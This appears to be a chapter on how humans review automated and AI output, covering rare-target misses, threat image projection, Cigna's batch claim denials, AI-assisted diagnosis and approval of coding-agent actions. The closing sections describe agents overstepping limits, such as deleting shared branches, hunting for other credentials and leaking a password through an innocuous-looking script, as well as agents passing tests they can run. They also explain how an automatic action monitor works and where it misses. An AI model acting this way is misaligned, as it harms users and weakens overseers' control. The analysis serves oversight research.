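Even when the image stays in view, people miss more targets if targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures that imitated baggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

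Wolfe illustrated the effect with 20 bags that contain guns or knives, as WBUR (2011) reported. If they are mixed with 20 harmless bags, a typical searcher misses about four of the weapons. The same searcher misses eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a pile of 1,000.

One explanation is that people adapt sensibly to what they usually see. If only 1% of items contain a target, someone who always answers "nothing there" is right 99% of the time. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who search for rare targets look at fewer objects and give up sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests that they have become more reluctant to report a target. They may also have become worse at telling a weapon from a harmless object. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments people miss targets partly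 because they get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants on screen whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity did little to improve their predictions of misses. They don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because rarity separately predicted misses in some analyses. If they are largely right, boredom causes many of the misses, as the prediction about AI review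 assumes.

People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who reviews output with many possible kinds of fault, because even if 5% of an AI system's reports contain an error, a particular kind of error may appear in only one report in a thousand.

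*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several obvious remedies that have failed. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at did not reduce it, and neither did showing half the items at a time. Showing half the items at a time is a small case of task decomposition, and its failure suggests that dividing a search into smaller searches won't by itself help people find rare faults.

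Researchers did eliminate the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People then often picked the real target when there was one. But they also picked an item when there was no target, so somebody still has to decide whether each chosen item is a target. When another team added that decision as a separate step, the effect came back.

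### Whether the laboratory results hold at work

The laboratory tasks are much simpler than the real ones, and many of the volunteers are students with nothing at stake, but professionals show the same effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* summarises a 2013 study in which newly trained American airport screeners searched five sets of bags. Banned items were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common. The screeners found a larger share of the banned items in that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

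Targets are also rarer at work than in most laboratory experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate well below 1% in both cancer screening and baggage checks. This rarity would make the problem worse at work, although training and the fear of missing a bomb may partly offset it.

Catch rates in the field are hard to interpret. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests at American airports, in which testers tried to get weapons and mock explosives past the whole checkpoint, so it depends on more than how well screeners read X-rays. The laboratory results are good evidence that rarity lowers the catch rate, but an employer cannot use them to predict the catch rate in a particular job.

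### What a second check adds

If one inspector misses too many faults, an employer can add a second. Suppose 100 items are faulty and each inspector catches 80% of the faulty items they check. The first catches 80 and misses 20. If the second checks just as carefully and independently of the first, they catch 16 of those 20, so the pair catches 96.

Suppose the second inspector trusts the first and examines only half of what the first has passed. They see ten of the 20 remaining faults and catch eight, so the pair's catch rate falls to 88%. Both inspectors have still signed off every item, so the records look the same as before.

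The calculation also fails if some faults are hard for everyone to see. Suppose ten of the 100 faults are invisible to both inspectors, who each catch eight-ninths of the other 90. Each still catches 80% overall. But of the 20 faults that the first inspector misses, ten are invisible, and the second catches about nine of the other ten. Together they catch about 89, and a third inspector would add only about one more, however careful.

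Experiments that show people the same display twice suggest that both kinds of miss exist. *Errors in visual search* concludes that misses are almost completely random when the target is clearly visible, but that people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets again. In one condition of *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance. The same person looked both times, and two people might differ more in what they overlook. Still, a second look is most useful against lapses of attention, and an employer needs a different kind of check to find faults that everybody overlooks.

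The second inspector also has a harder job, because the first has made faults rarer and people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. The careful reviewer in the earlier example left ten faults among 950 AI outputs, so a colleague who checks those outputs faces a fault rate of about 1% instead of 5%. The colleague may therefore catch less than 80% of the remaining faults, even if they are as able and diligent as the first reviewer.

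Research on double checking has given mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another in which a second searcher did not, and add that the extra person may cost too much in practice.

### Planted threats at the airport

A baggage screener judges one X-ray image at a time. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the job as deciding within seconds whether a bag is harmless or needs a further search, usually a test for explosives and a search by hand. The screener can therefore stop a bag, and the further search shows whether stopping it was right. But nobody searches the bags the screener lets through, so an airport would not normally learn what the screener had missed.

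Many airports get around this by planting fake threats, a technique called threat image projection. A computer merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, they see a message that the threat was artificial. The system records the share of planted threats that each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose share falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they can return to work.

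*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined the system at one European airport, where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers showed 600 of the images to 51 of the airport's screeners, who judged about a third of them unrealistic, either because the threat looked wrongly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. One image showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common when the computer placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65% of images) than in a bag (8%).

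Planted threats are probably easier to find than real ones, so the 88% overstates how many real weapons the screeners would catch. The score is better for comparing screeners, since people who do well on planted threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test. Like any catch rate, it means little without the share of harmless bags that the screener stops.

Planted threats may also improve the search itself, because they make threats seem more common. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who looked for a T among Ls. In the first experiment, a T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and told the students afterwards where the planted T was. The students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with no increase in false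 alarms. In a later experiment, planted targets raised the catch rate modestly, from 69% to 74%.

The gain depended on which targets the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that this happened because they looked first at items that resembled the more frequently planted letter. They did not inspect more items in total.

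Evidence from airports is encouraging but thin. Becker and colleagues cite research that found detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not. But airports that adopt it may differ in other ways, and much of the performance data is classified. Screeners also said the system made the work more engaging, which matters if mind wandering causes many misses. It probably helps maintain their skill too, since most would otherwise hardly ever see a bomb on the screen.

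Testing or training reviewers with planted faults requires knowing the faults in advance. An airport can plant a gun because people know what one looks like in an X-ray. A company can alter a figure in an AI-written report or delete a clause from a contract, and count how many reviewers notice. But it cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of, and reviewers who practise on altered figures may get no better at finding a bad argument. Scoring is also uncertain when a task is hard to evaluate. If a reviewer misses the planted error but rejects the report for another reason, the company may be unable to tell whether the reviewer was wrong or had found a real fault.

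## Doctors who check a machine's output

Doctors have checked machines' output both very badly and very well, and the difference lies mostly in how their employers or researchers set up the work. Doctors have far more training than baggage screeners, so the fact that some still do it badly suggests that rubber-stamping doesn't come mainly from a lack of skill.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, the insurer that managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's doctors had signed the denial letter. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

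Cigna's system for reviewing claims is called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness, and software compares claims with the list. Former employees say that the company's doctors then reject the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said that rejecting 50 claims takes ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

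At that average, doctors spent a total of about 100 hours on the 300,000 denials. Three doctors signed at least 264,000 of them. By comparison, Cigna's targets in early 2022 allowed four minutes to decide a prior authorization, a request to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. At four minutes each, the PXDX claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for those two months.

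Before the quick signature, Cigna paid these small claims without a careful review. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing a small claim used to cost the company more than paying it. PXDX made small claims cheap to deny. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let it reject 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million.

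On Babbage's principle, an employer would give such work to a clerk. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna had to use doctors and saved on their time instead. The job still required a medical licence but now took almost no medical skill, which makes it a clear case of deskilling. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, much as Ford rated departments by parts per worker.

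Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. The company declined to answer further questions. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures on the scorecards were denials.

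The share of these denials that were wrong is unknown. Most may have been correct, and Muney says the list picks out claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot tell which are wrong, so the signature adds no check on the software's decisions.

Appeals could expose mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. Nationwide, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

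Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. California requires insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members sued the company in federal court there in 2023, alleging that it had broken this rule. California has since passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, which allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary and requires them to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to check which files the doctors opened and for how long.

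### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Cigna's doctors had no time to review anything, but Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave their participants as much time as they wanted in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Although the researchers call the 48 participants physicians, 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and could replay a recording as often as they liked.

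An AI system recommended an answer for every recording, and the participants were free to overrule it. They had read that the system was 96% accurate in validation tests, but the researchers had edited its recommendations to get steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so they rejected 58% of its wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

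The participants would have done better without the AI. Half of them had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, and these unaided answers did not get significantly worse from block to block. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

A common proposal for preventing automation bias is to have people commit to their own view before seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers expected this to help. In the last block, people who did so got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Over all four blocks, the two groups did about equally well. With only 24 people in each group, the result is better evidence that the method failed to help than that it does harm.

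Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, because their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This was reasonable. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 22 recordings in 100, and the AI will be right about 19 of those. A doctor who believes the 96% figure should usually defer to the AI when they disagree.

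A doctor's rate of disagreement with the AI is a better warning that the AI is failing than any single disagreement. This doctor would disagree with the AI on about two in ten recordings if it worked as advertised, and on eight in ten if it were always wrong. A hospital could count disagreements automatically. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) proposes that hospitals evaluate disagreement rates as a safety indicator.

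Real systems seldom fail so completely or so fast, and a doctor at a bedside knows more about the patient than a recording reveals. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Any confusion this caused probably does not explain the fall, because the unaided answers held up on the same mismatched recordings.

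### How far experience protects a reviewer

Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results, but few of their participants were very experienced. Sánchez describes an experiment that is a better test of the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

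| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced doctors rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. An employer who replaced them with novices would lose a good deal of protection against the system's mistakes, and would not notice until the system made some. The danger is smaller in normal practice, because few hospitals would use a system that was wrong 30% of the time, as the one in the experiment was.

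An AI can also mislead a reviewer when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, who looked at the same images with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was normal.

Training and explanations have not reliably solved the problem. In another trial that Sánchez covers, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7% in one study. When the AI also explained its predictions, their accuracy was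 63.9%, not a statistically significant improvement.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct output. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI correctly flagged every severe case. Without it, the cardiologists had misdiagnosed about a fifth of these cases, and most of the errors persisted after they saw the AI's answer. Telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped, because they needed a way to find out when the AI was right.

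Sánchez suggests that checking an AI's output is easier when the AI points to something the doctor can inspect, such as a spot on an image. When it offers a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis from scratch. In a trial, 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez's suggestion would explain why the physicians gained so little from GPT-4, but it remains a hypothesis because the trial did not test it.

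### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bainbridge's argument about practice implies that working with AI may weaken the skill a reviewer needs. The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves, and the doctor decides whether each mark is right.

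Four Polish clinics installed an AI system for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

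Although the title contains the word "deskilling", the study tests for skill decay, since the doctors still had to find adenomas unaided. Nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma, so these percentages don't measure what share of adenomas the doctors found. The percentage may have fallen because the doctors missed more adenomas or because fewer patients had one. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the study was observational, and they could not rule out other differences between the two groups of patients.

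Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

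The study also does not show why detection was low in the colonoscopies with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials had led people to expect an increase of about eight percentage points. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas or the doctors may have been busier, either of which would lower the rate with or without AI. The doctors may also have searched less carefully even with the AI on. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed.

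Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), that doctors who work with a reliable tool shift their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the ability to work without the tool, and recommend regular practice with the AI off. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the matter.

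A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal.

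This result is precise enough to make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely. After the AI was gone, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their odds before they had it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69, although it refers to adenomas of any size. The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had the AI, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% after it was gone. The last rate was not significantly different from the first after adjustment for differences between patients.

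Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Doctors may search less carefully while they are used to the AI's help and recover when they have to work without it. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Young doctors who learn with AI from the start are a separate concern. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that such trainees did better in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, but they studied only six people.

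On this evidence, a temporary loss of vigilance is more plausible than a rapid loss of skill. Neither study shows how ten years of working with AI would affect doctors.

### How Swedish radiologists read mammograms with AI

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial with about 106,000 women compared this routine with a procedure in which an AI system decided how many radiologists would read each one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

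1. The AI gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of the women at each score.
2. One radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists first read the images without the marks and then turned them on.
4. The system flagged the riskiest 1%. The radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.

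Earlier studies of the same software had found that images with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detects. Such cancers are therefore almost nine times as common in that tenth of the images as in the whole population. The procedure assigned the second radiologist to the images where there was most to find, and cancer's higher frequency there should also help people notice it. The other nine-tenths became harder to search, because cancer was rarer there and the radiologist could see the low score from the start. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience were allowed to read those images alone.

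Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women when they used AI and 262 among 52,872 women when they did not. Using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

To find out how many cancers the radiologists missed, which these figures don't show, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The reported rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Screening with AI therefore caught 338 of 420 known cancers, or 80.5%, while two radiologists without AI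 caught 262 of 355, or 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a clear result.

The improvement is real, but its benefit to patients is less certain. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers, and the second difference could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have been discovered within two years otherwise. Finding them early helps if they would have become dangerous, but otherwise leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of very early cancer was no more common. This suggests that finding the extra cancers was useful, but the trial did not measure deaths. Its firmest result is that interval cancers did not become much more common when the radiologists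 did 44% fewer readings. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

The 80.5% measures how well the radiologists and the AI together found cancer, so it is also not the rate at which radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. It counts as misses some tumours that nobody could have seen at the time. To measure how well radiologists correct the AI, one would have to know how many cancers the AI scored as low risk and how many of those the radiologists found anyway.

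### What separated the mammography trial from the failures

| | Cigna claims | Heart sounds | Colonoscopy | Mammography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of work** | A batch of claims | One recording | One examination | One woman's images |
| **Standard** | The company's list | The doctor's own ear | The doctor's eye, then a laboratory test | The doctor's eye, then a biopsy |
| **Time** | 1.2 seconds per claim | Unlimited | Normal clinical pace | Normal clinical pace |
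| **Power to stop** | Formally yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by recalling the woman |
| **Faults caught** | Unknown | 58% of the AI's wrong answers in the last block | Unknown | 80.5% of cancers |
| **Skill** | Hardly used | Stable, but confidence fell | Possibly a temporary decline | Not measured |

Reviewers clearly need enough time, which Cigna's doctors did not have. But time is not sufficient, since the people who listened to heart sounds had as much as they wanted and could overrule the AI. Forming a view before seeing the AI's output does not explain why some reviewers succeeded and others failed either, because both the Swedish radiologists and half of the heart-sound participants did so.

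The most obvious difference is that the Swedish AI worked well throughout, while the researchers in the heart-sound experiment made theirs fail. The mammography trial is therefore weak evidence that radiologists would notice a failing system. Sánchez describes an AI for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, which doctors could not have worked out from seeing one alert at a time.

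Somebody has to monitor the system as a whole. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, the new cases differed enough from earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a case needed adjusting. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such shifts.

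Doctors also had a different role in the Swedish procedure. Cigna's software and the heart-sound AI each gave a verdict for the doctor to accept or reject. The mammography AI mainly showed radiologists where to look most closely, and they still read every woman's images themselves. They could examine any spot it marked and, if unsure, take the case to a meeting of two radiologists. Other programmes keep the human judgement even more independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a design in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI can only send additional cases to the joint meeting.

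Most importantly, mistakes in breast screening can be detected. A biopsy shows whether a recall was justified, and interval cancers give an estimate of what the screening missed. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma, but nobody counted the adenomas that the Polish doctors missed, so people still disagree about what happened there. The heart-sound procedure did not include telling participants whether they were right.

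The four studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, it is hard to blame rubber-stamping on a lack of skill, because Cigna's doctors were fully qualified but had no chance to use what they knew. The Swedish result depended on two years of follow-up and a cancer registry that recorded the women whose tumours screening had missed. Nobody appears to keep a comparable record of patients who paid bills that Cigna should have covered.

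## Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents

Programmers approve nearly everything their coding agents propose, even though they have more freedom as reviewers than Cigna's doctors had. They usually choose what to ask of the agent, can take as long as they like over each approval, and often have to live with the result.

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files and run commands on a computer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such agents plan a step, act, and observe the outcome in a loop. The surrounding software can pause the loop before an action and ask the user for approval.

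Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally required the user's approval for every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, such as one that deletes a folder. The user sees the command or the proposed edit and can approve it, refuse it, or turn off approval requests for commands of that kind.

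### What users approve and what they miss

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these figures alone do not show that users had stopped reading the requests.

The company therefore measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

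Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests. They are different people from the testers, but if a tired user refuses 5% of dangerous commands and 3% of all requests, that user approves nearly everything, whether or not it is dangerous.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so real users may do better. But real dangerous commands are often harder to recognise than the ones in the test. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked faster.

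Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from the user. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the study, or 89%.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, so some commands were apparently hard for both to catch. Adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

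Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that interrupt less get more done.

### A year of requests

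Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. In a year of 250 working days, the programmer gets 50,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Spending five seconds on each request takes about 17 minutes a day. Spending a minute on each would take three hours and 20 minutes, which might be more time than the agent saves.

The programmer stops about 14 of the 100 harmful actions at the testers' average catch rate, and five at the rate for long sessions. An automatic check with an 89% catch rate stops 89.

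The automatic check also blocks some harmless actions. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, which would be about 200 a year here. Nearly a third of the 289 blocked actions would be harmful, compared with one in 500 of the original requests. A person who reviews only the blocked actions should find it easier to stay alert, because harmful actions are no longer rare among them, but would never see the 11 harmful actions that the check let through.

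Few blocked actions reach a person. The agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

Harmful actions by coding agents often look like ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic logs such incidents among its own staff. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials.

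Suppose an agent cannot upload a report because its login fails. It asks to search the settings files for another password, which programmers do all the time. It then asks to save a 40-line script called "fix_upload", most of which does what the name suggests. Finally, it asks to run the script, and this request shows only the script's name. If the script uses a colleague's password to post the report on a public website, the programmer has approved a leak without seeing it described anywhere.

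Unlike parts that have passed Ford's gauges, two acceptable commands can do damage together.

Auto mode deals with some of this. When an agent writes a script and then runs it, the checking model evaluates what the script does. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which the engineers withhold in case they lead it to a bad decision.

It still missed 17% of a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. The set contains only cases that somebody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

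The user can also let the agent finish and then review all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for logical units of work, because a person can then judge related actions together. It suits changes that are easy to undo, which include most file edits when version control keeps earlier copies. Auto mode lets agents edit files within a project without any check. But a review at the end comes too late to stop an agent from publishing a password or deleting a database. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

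Users do object when they can see the whole task. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Some may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, but the figure suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny still care about the result.

### What experienced developers rely on

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, most of them with at least seven years' programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many relied on the plan when they reviewed the result and assumed that the agent had followed it. One said that all that mattered was what the agent had done in the end, then explained, "I just look at the plan."

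They also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A software test runs the code on a chosen input and passes if the result matches the expected one. Reid and colleagues consider software an exception among the jobs given to agents, because a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

A test covers only what its author thought to check. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, especially when the agent also writes the tests. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that if an agent can run the checker while it works, a passing score does not show that the agent built what the user requested.

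Some of the developers also trusted agents more when they knew less. One had recently shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Others were stricter. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how the code worked.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents heavily, so the interviews show which shortcuts exist but not how common they are. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. They split the work themselves, partly so that they could test each piece separately, and this made checking easier. In this form of task decomposition, the reviewer divides the work and keeps the whole design in mind.

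### Reviewing more code than people can read

A second programmer normally reviews a change before it is added to a company's shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, and the reviewer comments on it, approves it or sends it back.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

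| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the rest without it. Some of the additional silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but probably not all of them.

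AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same authors. That time includes waiting, so it does not show that reviewers read more carefully.

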